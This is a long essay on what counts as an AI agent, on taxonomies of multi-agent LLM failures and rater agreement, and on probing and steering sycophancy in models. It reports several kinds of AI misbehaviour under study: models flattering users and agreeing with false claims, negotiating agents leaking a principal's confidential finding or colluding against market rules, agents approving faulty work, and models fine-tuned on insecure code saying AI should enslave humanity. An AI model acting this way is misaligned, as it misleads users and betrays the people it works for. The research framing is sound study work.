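Kenton and colleagues reached a different verdict on the thermostat once they took its designers into account. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices like this one. They start from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They claim that an observer judging whether a system has any of these features must first make a choice that facts about the system do not determine. They call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

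An observer has to draw a boundary around a system before deciding whether it is an agent. The boundary around a person wielding a stick may or may not include the stick. An observer can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, treating the rest as part of the surroundings, and the best policy for the "agent" may differ between the two. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. An observer may therefore find an agent using one set of variables but not another.

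Whether a system has a goal depends on a choice by the observer, because every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees does what it would do if 20 degrees were its goal. Any behaviour is optimal for a system that values every outcome at zero. An observer therefore needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, such as how much attributing the goal helps in understanding the system. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on how the observer describes it. A policy that gives different actions for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation. But it always gives the same action for the same input, so an observer could also call it a fixed function.

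Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof, and a mathematical definition of a frame, to later work.

The argument about goals is the weakest of the four. Many goals fit a system's behaviour when people only observe it, but an experiment can rule out most of them. If somebody opens a window on a cold day, a working thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, while a broken one does nothing. The experimenter still has to choose which variables to change and measure, but after that the system's behaviour determines the result.

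### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of a perspective rather than of a system, and so not objective. They also consider behaviour alone unreliable evidence of agency, since a system may mimic an agent without working like one. They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they transform information.

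- *Class I* systems react to the present input and have no memory. At most they scale the input and add noise, so one could recover it from the output.
- *Class II* systems have memory and can change the input irreversibly, but they do so by a fixed rule.
- *Class III* systems have a rule that itself changes as a result of what the system has done.

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all Class III systems are. They illustrate the classes by simulating a thermostat, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received) and a memristor with extra parts that slowly adjust its sensitivity. When they fed all three a signal of rising frequency, only the third showed a lasting change in how strongly it responded.

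The thermostat fits the scheme badly. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, but nobody can infer the temperature from the heater being on, since it is on at both 5 and 18 degrees. They list "bang-bang" thermostats, which are also either fully on or fully off, in Class II. The simulated thermostat doesn't settle which class is right, because its switch flips at regular intervals whatever the input. A thermostat with thresholds at 19 and 21 degrees also has a little memory. At 20 degrees, its heater is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down.

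A more serious difficulty is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on a choice. Let T be the rule a Class III system is currently using. An input I produces the output T(I), and a second rule, G, then produces the next T from the old T and that output. We can describe the same system with a single rule:

F(T, I) = (T(I), G(T, T(I))).

F takes the current T and an input, and produces the output and the next T. F itself never changes, so if we count T as part of the system's memory, the system has a fixed rule with memory and belongs in Class II. The travel assistant's notes can be classified in two ways as well. They are memory if the rule is the weights, but they are part of the rule if the rule is whatever turns the next message into an action. In the second case, the assistant changes its own rule whenever it updates its notes.

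Kagan and colleagues could reply that some parts of a system change much more slowly than others, as the sensitivity does in their adjustable memristor, and that the slow parts are the rule. The difference in speed is objective, but it is a difference of degree, so somebody would have to decide how slowly a part must change to count as part of the rule. Their hierarchy therefore needs a reference frame too.

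### Relative to a frame and still objective

That matters less if something can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, like velocity. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both velocities are matters of fact, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one from the other.

Choosing an agent's boundary is somewhat like choosing a reference frame for velocity. If a thermostat were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, the thermostat alone would not adapt, but the thermostat and its designers together would. Both claims follow from the same causal facts, and a person who prefers one boundary can work out what someone who prefers the other will find. Deciding which goals are "meaningful" is different because it involves setting a standard. Requiring a goal to help with prediction is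 like deciding how many centimetres make a man tall. Velocity also has exact rules for converting between frames, and Abel and colleagues have not yet supplied any for agency.

So the essence of agents could still be a property that depends on a frame, such as adapting relative to a certain boundary and certain variables. The comparison with velocity helps to show that such a property is objective, but not that it is an essence. A train passenger, her suitcase and a fly in the carriage are all moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but we can infer hardly anything else about them from their speed. To be the essence of agents, a relational property would also have to explain some of their other traits.

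### What competence implies

One theorem does connect a test of behaviour with a further trait. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. A *world model* here is an estimate of how likely each next situation is, given the present situation and an action. People also apply the term to learned simulators and to models that generate video, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

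The proof works by giving an agent goals and learning from its choices. Suppose a robot has a button that works with some probability P, which the researchers don't know. They ask it to turn left or right, then press the button ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds when the button works at most *r* times, and if it turns right, it succeeds when the button works more than *r* times. A perfect agent turns whichever way is more likely to succeed. If P is 0.3, it will turn right when *r* is 0, 1 or 2, and left from 3 onwards. Researchers who see it switch at 3 can infer that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 1,000 presses, they could narrow the range to about 0.001. Similar tests for every situation and action would give them the whole model.

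Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If *n* is more than 1, researchers can then extract an estimate P̂ of each probability P such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent succeeds only half as often as it could on goals of up to 51 steps, the error for a P of 0.5 is at most 0.14. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, it is at most 0.014. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a P of 0.001 and 51 steps, it is about 0.009, nine times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

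The theorem applies to a simple environment with finitely many situations and probabilities that never change, where the agent can see everything and get from any situation to any other. A railway network with strikes and timetable changes does not meet these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of them and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent they tested failed completely at some goals.

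Here a test of behaviour supports a conclusion about what an agent has learned, whatever its architecture or training. The conclusion also carries over from one agent to another, as we should expect of a projectible category. If two agents meet the 5,001-step standard in the same environment, the estimates researchers extract from them can differ by at most 0.028 when P is 0.5. The theorem also gives Davoody Beni some support, since a model of what each action would lead to contains much of the information that counterfactual reasoning requires.

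The main theorem does not show that agents in general have an essence, however. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals concern only the next step need no world model. If going left leads to food more often than going right, left is the best choice whether the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1, so the choice does not reveal the chances. They also point out that the main theorem establishes only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A world model might therefore follow from general competence without explaining it, much as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from what a triangle is. World models are also not unique to competent agents, since a weather simulator has one but makes no choices.

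### The three systems compared

People who build systems like the travel assistant sometimes define an agent by its parts. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on AI for cosmology research, models an agent as a language model together with its context and tools. This gives a clear way to recognise one sort of agent, but no reason to think that every agent must have a language model. The table lists this definition with the other criteria.

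| Criterion | Thermostat | Chess program | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a language model with context and tools | no | no | yes |
| Adapts if its actions have new effects | no | no | yes, while it can read and note the results |
| Adapts, counting its makers as part of it | yes | yes | yes |
| Models the outcomes of its possible actions | no | yes, in chess | only if its predictions affect its choices |
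| Changes its own rule (Class III) | no | no | depends on whether its notes are part of the rule |
| Succeeds at many different goals with many steps | no | no | only in environments where tests confirm it |

All three systems qualify only if we count their makers as part of them, but then too many other things qualify as well. A doorstop, for example, would count as adapting to a wider gap under the door, even though its carpenter does the adapting.

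Few people would object if the thermostat didn't count as an agent. The chess program is a harder case. It looks further ahead than most people can, but it can't notice that the rules have changed or take up any goal except winning. Its world model is exact only because programmers wrote the rules of chess into it, and the theorem doesn't apply to the program. Whether people call it an agent will depend on whether they care more about planning or about learning from results, and no fact about the program settles which matters more.

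### Whether there is one thing to define

Perhaps all agents at least approach a single ideal. In many arguments about advanced AI, an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and acts to maximize its expected utility. The usual reason for expecting agents to become like this is that others can exploit those that don't. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with.

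But an agent can avoid such losses without a complete ranking of its options. Suppose the travel assistant prefers a cheap ticket to an expensive one for the same train but has no preference between morning and evening trains. It could lose money by swapping a cheap morning ticket for an expensive evening one, then swapping that for an expensive morning one. It can avoid this by accepting only swaps that are definite improvements, without ranking morning against evening. So the argument does not show that all agents must come to maximise a utility function.

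This counts against one ideal of agency but not against weaker definitions. Richens and colleagues, for example, assume only that an agent is competent. There is also a decent argument that agents form a causal kind. Natural selection and training by reward both favour systems that keep reaching some outcome as conditions change, and this pressure could produce memory, planning and flexible behaviour together, though in different degrees. Language models are a harder case, because much of their agent-like behaviour probably comes from learning to predict what people write. If so, they resemble human agents partly because they copy them, and their traits might stop occurring together under conditions in which a human's would not.

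Looking for one agent in each system may also be a mistake. A person usually has her own goals, knowledge, plans and means of acting, but in the travel assistant, the traveller supplies the goal, the notes hold some of the knowledge, the model plans, and the tools make the booking. Kenton and colleagues analyse a training method in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each will bring. They find two agents if they include the critic's predictions among the variables, since the actor adapts to the predictions and the critic adapts to make them accurate, but only one if they leave the predictions out. They consider both descriptions accurate.

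Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency emerges from social interactions rather than belonging to an individual. They say it is inseparable from accountability and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They warn that calling a model "agentic" can shift the blame for what it does from the company to the network.

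Assigning blame for an AI agent's mistake doesn't show how the agent behaves. If a travel assistant books a ticket for the wrong week, a court can decide who should pay, which no experiment on the assistant's weights could establish. But to find out whether the assistant will look for another way to book when its first attempt is blocked, someone has to block that attempt and observe what the assistant does.

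## Whether failure categories hold across raters and systems

If the travel assistant books a ticket for the wrong week, its developers will want to name the failure so they can count others like it and look for a remedy. They could say that the assistant disobeyed an instruction, failed to ask which week the traveller meant, or never checked the booking. All three may be true. The names will be of little use if two developers apply them differently, or if the names don't make sense for an assistant built differently.

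### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Developers often divide a job among several agents, each a language model with its own role, such as planning, writing or testing a program. A *framework* is the software that connects the agents in such a *multi-agent system*, and a *trace* records everything the agents wrote and did in one run.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent LLM systems. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks without a fixed list of failures to look for. They noted what went wrong and grouped similar notes into categories, a method social scientists call *open coding*. Three annotators then used the draft categories to label five traces and revised the definitions, repeating this for three rounds in total. The finished taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups.

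| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
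| Checking the work | stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Most of these names describe what a reader can see in a trace. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of ways to analyse qualitative data, classifies MAST as work that finds patterns across cases without explaining them. Cemri and colleagues themselves note that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes.

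After the three rounds, the annotators' agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model apply the definitions, and its agreement with the human annotators was 0.77. On two systems not used to build the taxonomy, agreement was 0.79. The language model labeled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

### Agreement beyond chance

Those figures are not percentages. Two people who label traces at random will still agree on some of them, and *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, measures how much better than that two raters do:

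κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each answered at random but said "yes" and "no" just as often. Suppose the raters look for a common failure in 100 traces, and then for a rare one.

| | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 10 |
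| Both say no | 40 | 75 |
| Agreement (Pₒ) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement by chance (Pₑ) | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| κ | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The two raters agree on 80 traces each time. But each rater finds the rare failure in only 15 traces, so chance alone would produce an agreement rate of 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Both raters found the rare failure in five of the 25 traces where at least one did.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three raters judge four traces, and 3, 2, 0 and 0 of them see a failure, all the pairs agree on the first, third and fourth traces, but only one pair in three agrees on the second. The average agreement is 0.83. Five of the 12 answers are "yes", so chance agreement is (5/12)² + (7/12)² = 0.51, and κ is 0.66.

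By these standards 0.88 is high, but it comes from a handful of traces labeled by people who had just spent three rounds settling the definitions. Some failure modes are also rare. Ignoring another agent's input makes up 1.9% of the failures in the full collection, so the annotators may have seen few if any examples of it.

Even a κ of 1 would establish only *reliability*, which is agreement among the people who apply a category. It would not establish *validity*, which means that the category matches something real in what it sorts. An agent may repeat a step because it lost the earlier result from its context, because it received an error that looked temporary, or because its instructions tell it to try everything twice. Three raters could spot the repetition every time without learning its cause, and a developer who fixed the first cause would leave the other two in place. Raters would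 also agree perfectly about which of the 2,000 chat assistants had odd serial numbers, but the tester learned nothing about the assistants' habits from those numbers.

Low agreement between raters doesn't prove that the failures in a category have no common cause. Any particular trait may be missing from some members of a causal kind, so raters may disagree about which failures belong to it. But poor agreement makes the cause harder to find, because two laboratories that study "repetition" may be studying different sets of runs.

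### Later annotators

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which three annotators independently labelled 536 failed runs of three frameworks on web tasks, using four categories that could overlap. Agreement was 0.574 on the exact set of categories and 0.374 on repeated or stalled progress, the single category with the lowest agreement.

The agreement figures of 0.88 and 0.374 are for different categories, so they don't show that agreement on MAST fell once outsiders used it. Luan and colleagues made "repeated or stalled progress" by merging two MAST modes, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop. They merged two others into a category of unresolved problems, which they widened to include execution failures. Matching an exact set is also harder than matching one label, because raters must agree on all four categories. κ was between 0.69 and 0.72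 for the presence of each of the other three categories.

Pairs of annotators agreed about the weak category 79% of the time, not much better than the 67% or so expected by chance. Its rule requires repetition after the trace has shown that the current plan cannot succeed, and excludes a single justified retry. An annotator therefore has to decide when a plan became hopeless and whether a retry was reasonable, and the trace doesn't always make either clear.

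A fourth annotator reviewed every case and produced the final labels. In 86 cases, this reviewer added "repeated or stalled progress" where none of the first three had marked it. The reviewer also removed the label for breaking a task constraint from 16 cases where all three had applied it. A later reviewer can therefore judge a unanimous label to be wrong, though that judgment doesn't prove the final labels valid, since it is one more reading of the same trace. Luan and colleagues describe their categories as observable symptoms and do not claim that they are causal mechanisms.

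Other groups have built taxonomies for narrower fields. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten ways teams of medical agents go wrong, such as following the agent with the most senior role instead of the evidence. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had grounded their discussion, for example by confirming a count before relying on it.

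| Source | Who judged what | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | three annotators, five traces a round, 14 modes | 0.88 |
| Zhu and colleagues | two clinical experts, 360 logs, average over ten modes | 0.76 |
| Zhu and colleagues | three medical experts, 400 cases, average over ten modes | 0.631 |
| Luan and colleagues | three annotators, 536 runs, exact set of four categories | 0.574 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | four experts, grounding only | 0.398 |
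| Luan and colleagues | three annotators, 536 runs, repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 |

These κ values don't provide a ranking of taxonomies, because κ also depends on how common a failure is among the cases that the raters see. Zhu and colleagues' automated auditor found agents repeating their initial views in 98.42% of cases. Two raters who said "yes" that often would agree by chance about 97% of the time, leaving very little room for the agreement beyond chance that κ measures. For the 400-case check, Zhu and colleagues chose 20 flagged and 20 unflagged examples of each mode, which avoids the problem but produces a mixture that wouldn't occur in practice. The figures do support the conclusion that people can apply many of these categories well above chance, and that they do worst when judging what an agent should have done.

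### The same names in other systems

Reliable labels might still describe only the systems they were developed on. One sign that a category is worth applying to a new system is that it predicts something there. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs with three language models and finds incorrect checking more often in the failed runs for all three: 66% against 14% for the first, 83% against 43% for the second, and 94% against 50% for the third. The category separates failure from success much better for the first model than for the other two. Part of the link is built into the definition, because an agent checks incorrectly when it approves a faulty result, and a run that ends with a faulty result has usually failed.

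How often a failure mode occurs can change greatly even when the models stay the same. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a cheaper model repairs software and may consult a stronger one. When the cheaper model worked alone, faulty or missing checks were the main problem in 86% of its failed runs. With a learned rule for when to consult, that share fell to 34%, and ignoring the advisor's input became the main problem in 58%. When the framework's own coordinating agent decided when to consult, ignored input was never the main problem, but the cheaper model also had far less advice to ignore, because the coordinator asked for it only 0.41 times per run, against 2.78 under the learned rule. *Ask Your Advisor* concludes that a failure profile is a property of the whole system rather than of the models in it.

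*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three failures by teams of agents that estimate probabilities. Two fit MAST's modes. In the third, the agents drifted towards a midpoint between their estimates, which no single mode matches cleanly. The paper's nearest candidate is mode 2.4, which it describes as agents arriving at different interpretations of the same target. But in MAST, mode 2.4 is withholding information, so the paper and MAST use the same number for different failures.

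The hardest test is a system with a different structure. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation, its *principal*. For example, a buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's. Each agent had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. From these runs, they built a taxonomy of 20 failure modes, which they compare with the nearest modes in MAST.

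| Relation to MAST | Number of modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5 | never checking another agent's claim |
| Sharper across a boundary | 6 | never contacting an agent that holds needed material |
| Reframed | 2 | revealing a principal's private information |
| New | 7 | colluding with other buyers against the rules of a market |

One of the reframed modes is withholding information. In MAST, an agent fails by withholding information from its teammates, but between agents working for different parties, the corresponding failure is telling the other side too much. In one dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the result, but the seller's agent had disclosed a confidential finding about who was to blame. Its job as a negotiator was to withhold that finding. Whether withholding counts as a failure therefore depends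 on whom the agent works for, and a complete account of what happened inside the model would not settle it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also list three MAST modes that do not arise when each agent keeps its own context: repeating steps, losing the conversation history and resetting the conversation. The claim is convincing for resetting the conversation if "the conversation" means one that all the agents share, but it is much less convincing for repeating steps. The same paper describes agents that kept asking a colleague for a document after being told that it was unavailable, and teams whose members kept asking one another questions and never submitted anything. The paper classes these failures as "delegation without integration", which it matches to MAST's mode of ignoring another agent's input, but an annotator trained on MAST might well have called them repetition.

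Some of the gaps may come from what the researchers were looking for. Shekkizhar and colleagues deliberately left out general model flaws and kept only failures that come from separating the agents. Two more MAST modes, drifting off the task and not knowing when to stop, are missing from their mapping, and they don't say why. They call the mapping approximate and report no agreement figure for it, so another team might sort the 20 modes differently.

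The comparison shows that some MAST categories presuppose a shared conversation or a common goal, and that nobody should expect the list to cover every multi-agent system. It doesn't show that the failures in each category lack a common cause. Altitude sickness occurs only at high altitude, but it has a cause, and doctors can predict its course in climbers they have never met. A failure mode confined to one design could also have a common cause. To find out, researchers would have to check whether its instances within that design come about in the same way, and neither taxonomy includes such a check.

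### The precedent in psychiatry

Psychiatrists faced much the same problem half a century earlier. In a comparison around 1970, psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than psychiatrists in London, even when both groups watched the same filmed interviews. In 1974 Joseph Fleiss, after whom the kappa for several raters is named, reviewed earlier studies with the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer. They found that agreement was poor or middling for most diagnoses.

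Spitzer later led the work on DSM-III, the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, published in 1980. It replaced loose descriptions with lists of criteria that clinicians could check, and for most disorders it left out theories of the cause, which psychiatrists disagreed about. The aim was for two clinicians who saw the same patient to reach the same diagnosis.

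Under the current edition, major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Such variation is equally compatible with a single causal kind, since one cause can produce different symptoms in different people, and with several disorders that happen to satisfy the same list. Clinicians can apply the list perfectly without finding out which is true.

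Doubts of this sort led the United States National Institute of Mental Health to begin developing the Research Domain Criteria in 2009. Thomas Insel, then its director, wrote in 2013 that the DSM was reliable but lacked validity. The newer scheme starts from functions such as responding to threats or holding something in memory. Researchers are meant to study each function at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour, even where the results cut across existing diagnoses. Classifications of AI failures by internal mechanism have a similar aim. The Research Domain Criteria are a framework for research and have not supplied diagnoses to replace the DSM, which clinicians still use.

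Psychiatrists also judge a diagnosis by whether patients who receive it respond to the same treatment, and categories of AI failure can be tested in a similar way. Luan and colleagues replayed each failed run up to a suspicious step, gave the agent an instruction suited to the failure's category, and let it continue. This repaired 20.15% of the failures. Intervening at a random step, without evidence about the symptoms, repaired 3.73%, and up to three fresh attempts at the whole task repaired 6.90%. However, the first method differed from the random one in both the step and the instruction, so the categories may have contributed little. A further experiment could keep the step fixed and swap the instructions, so that a stalled run received the instruction meant for a broken constraint. If the swapped instructions worked just as well, the categories would not help in choosing a repair, however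 well annotators agreed on them.

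## Whether one name for a failure means one cause

If an instruction fixes one stalled run but not another that looks the same, the two runs may have stalled for different reasons. Psychologists have found something similar in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received a shock after seeing the face, another watched somebody else receive the shock, and a third was only told that a shock would follow. When people could see the face clearly, all three groups had the same skin response. When it flashed by too quickly to be seen consciously, the groups that had felt or watched the shock still responded, but the group that had only been told about it did not.

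"Afraid of the face" was an accurate label for all three groups, but they differed in a way that only a further test revealed. People who study AI failures can also run further tests of behaviour, and they can look inside the model.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in a series of *layers*. After each layer it has a list of several thousand activations for every token, which we can treat as a point *h* in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers look for a direction in this space along which examples of a failure differ from other examples. The simplest method is to subtract one average from another:

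*w* = (average *h* with the behaviour) − (average *h* without it).

A *linear probe* uses such a direction as a detector. It multiplies each activation by the matching number in *w*, adds up the results, and classifies the example by whether the total is above a threshold. (Researchers can also find *w* by training it on labelled examples.)

If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the behaviour. But the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about the behaviour. If the flattering replies in an experiment were all in French and the others were not, a probe could score perfectly by detecting French, but it would then fail on flattery in English. Success on the probe's training examples is even weaker evidence. With 4,000 activations per token, a trained probe can almost always separate 4,000 examples perfectly, even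 if the labels only record whether each example's serial number is odd.

*Steering* adds a direction *w* to the activations *h* while the model is running, replacing *h* with *h* + α*w*. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses it. If the behaviour becomes more common, the direction can affect it, which a probe alone cannot show. But steering may produce a behaviour without reproducing its usual cause. Schulz and Scheuber recall that in 1958 a doctor described 42 patients whose psychosis under amphetamine looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia, yet people develop schizophrenia without taking the drug.

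Researchers can also remove a direction (*ablation*) and see whether the behaviour stops. If it stops, the behaviour depended on that direction. If it continues, that doesn't prove the direction played no part, because the model may have another way to produce the same result.

### Agreement and flattery

Developers often measure sycophancy with a single score. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy has a single mechanism. They gave models easy arithmetic and general knowledge questions, along with the user's answer. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, even though it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, this is *sycophantic agreement*. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, this is *genuine agreement*. *Sycophantic praise* is a gushing compliment to the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether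 or not the user's answer is right.

Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated a direction for each behaviour at every layer and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. They found the same pattern in four other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights.

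They then steered three of the models. The table shows how much each behaviour changed when they steered along its own direction, and the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. The figures are percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
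| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and sycophantic agreement are separate. When the researchers pushed the models towards agreeing with false claims, praise hardly rose, though it had room to. If a developer stops a model from giving in to users, the model may therefore still flatter them as much as before.

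The table is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the models agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the false ones. If a single dial controlled both kinds of agreement, turning it up could only make the models accept more false claims, and turning it down would mostly make them reject correct ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, so a single dial would have produced much the same figures.

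Their harder tests are more informative. One used questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver airport. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so steering could raise or lower sycophantic agreement. Yet steering along the direction for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as anything else. In another test, a user pressed a false belief over several turns. Steering along the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. The two directions differed much less in how often the model changed its position (0.14 against 0.10).

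A single dial doesn't fit those results well, but one mechanism for agreeing might still be at work in both behaviours. Suppose the model has one signal for agreement, *a*, and another at right angles to it for the truth of the answer, *t*. Sycophantic agreement then lies along *a* − *t* and genuine agreement along *a* + *t*, and the cosine between them is

(|*a*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*t*|²).

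The cosine is 0.99 when *t* is 7% as strong as *a*, and falls to 0.07 when *t* is 93% as strong. The figures for Qwen3-30B are therefore what we would expect if the model first computed a general signal for agreement and later computed whether the answer was true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

Craver thought human convention helps to settle questions like whether this is two mechanisms or one mechanism with an extra input. A developer may not need to settle it. If she can reduce agreement with false claims without reducing agreement with true ones, the distinction between the two kinds of agreement is useful to her either way.

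Other researchers had already successfully steered "sycophancy" along a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each one, so steering along it can change them all. Successfully steering a whole category therefore doesn't show that its members share a cause.

### Three motives in one model

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by its supposed motive, which may be warmth, a wish for approval, or a wish to avoid conflict. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants a colleague to approve misleading figures. They gave each situation to Gemma-2-9B several times, with instructions to respond as a person with one of these motives or as a neutral person. A language model that read only the replies identified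 the instructions 57.8% of the time. Linear probes on Gemma's activations identified them every time in new situations, from layer 14 onwards.

These two figures are closer than they look. The language model seems to have chosen among five conditions, including the neutral person and one who resisted pressure, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. It recognised approval-seeking replies 72% of the time but conflict-avoiding ones only 18.7%. The probes also had an easier task. Jain and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, and every prompt for a given motive contained the same description of a person, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which description the model had just read.

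To rule this out, they also used situations that created the pressure without any such description, and a probe separated the three motives 96.7% of the time. But different motives now went with different situations, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the wording. In a stricter test, they applied a probe from one setting to the other. It did poorly at first, but reached 81.7% at layer 22 once they subtracted a constant difference between the settings. Guessing among three motives would give about 33%, so the settings share something, though it could be a topic such as conflict rather than a reason for agreeing.

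The causal results give little support to three separate mechanisms. When Jain and colleagues added the directions for a motive to a neutral run, they reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. But when they removed the same directions from runs that had the description, the effect was less than 7% of that from wiping out the whole layer. The model could evidently produce the same behaviour in other ways.

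The abstract also states that the three modes rely on "distinct attention circuitry", but in the detailed findings Jain and colleagues report that the three motives mostly use the same *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. Of the 96 heads they examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other motives, and none mattered more for approval-seeking or for avoiding conflict. Removing the most important warmth heads together had less than 5% of the effect of removing the layer. All of these findings come from one model, so nobody yet knows whether others would divide in the same way.

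If two kinds of failure are separable in a model's activations, that may only give us a better way to tell them apart. A serial number engraved inside a watch identifies its maker more reliably than the style of the hands, but it doesn't explain how the watch keeps time. A direction helps explain a behaviour only if changing the direction changes the behaviour, and the case is stronger if the model also uses that direction without intervention. There is a good deal of this kind of evidence for the distinction between praise and agreement, but much less for the distinction between the three motives. If the probes for those motives mainly detect the instructions, they only recover labels that the researchers supplied.

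### Bad code, bad advice and villains

Researchers have also found failures that look different but may share a cause. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised tyrants or said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a class on security. The code was just as insecure, so the apparent intention behind it must have mattered.

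Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). A taxonomy based on behaviour would put insecure code, dangerous medical advice and hostility to humanity in separate classes. If one change inside the model produces all three, such a taxonomy separates behaviours that belong together.

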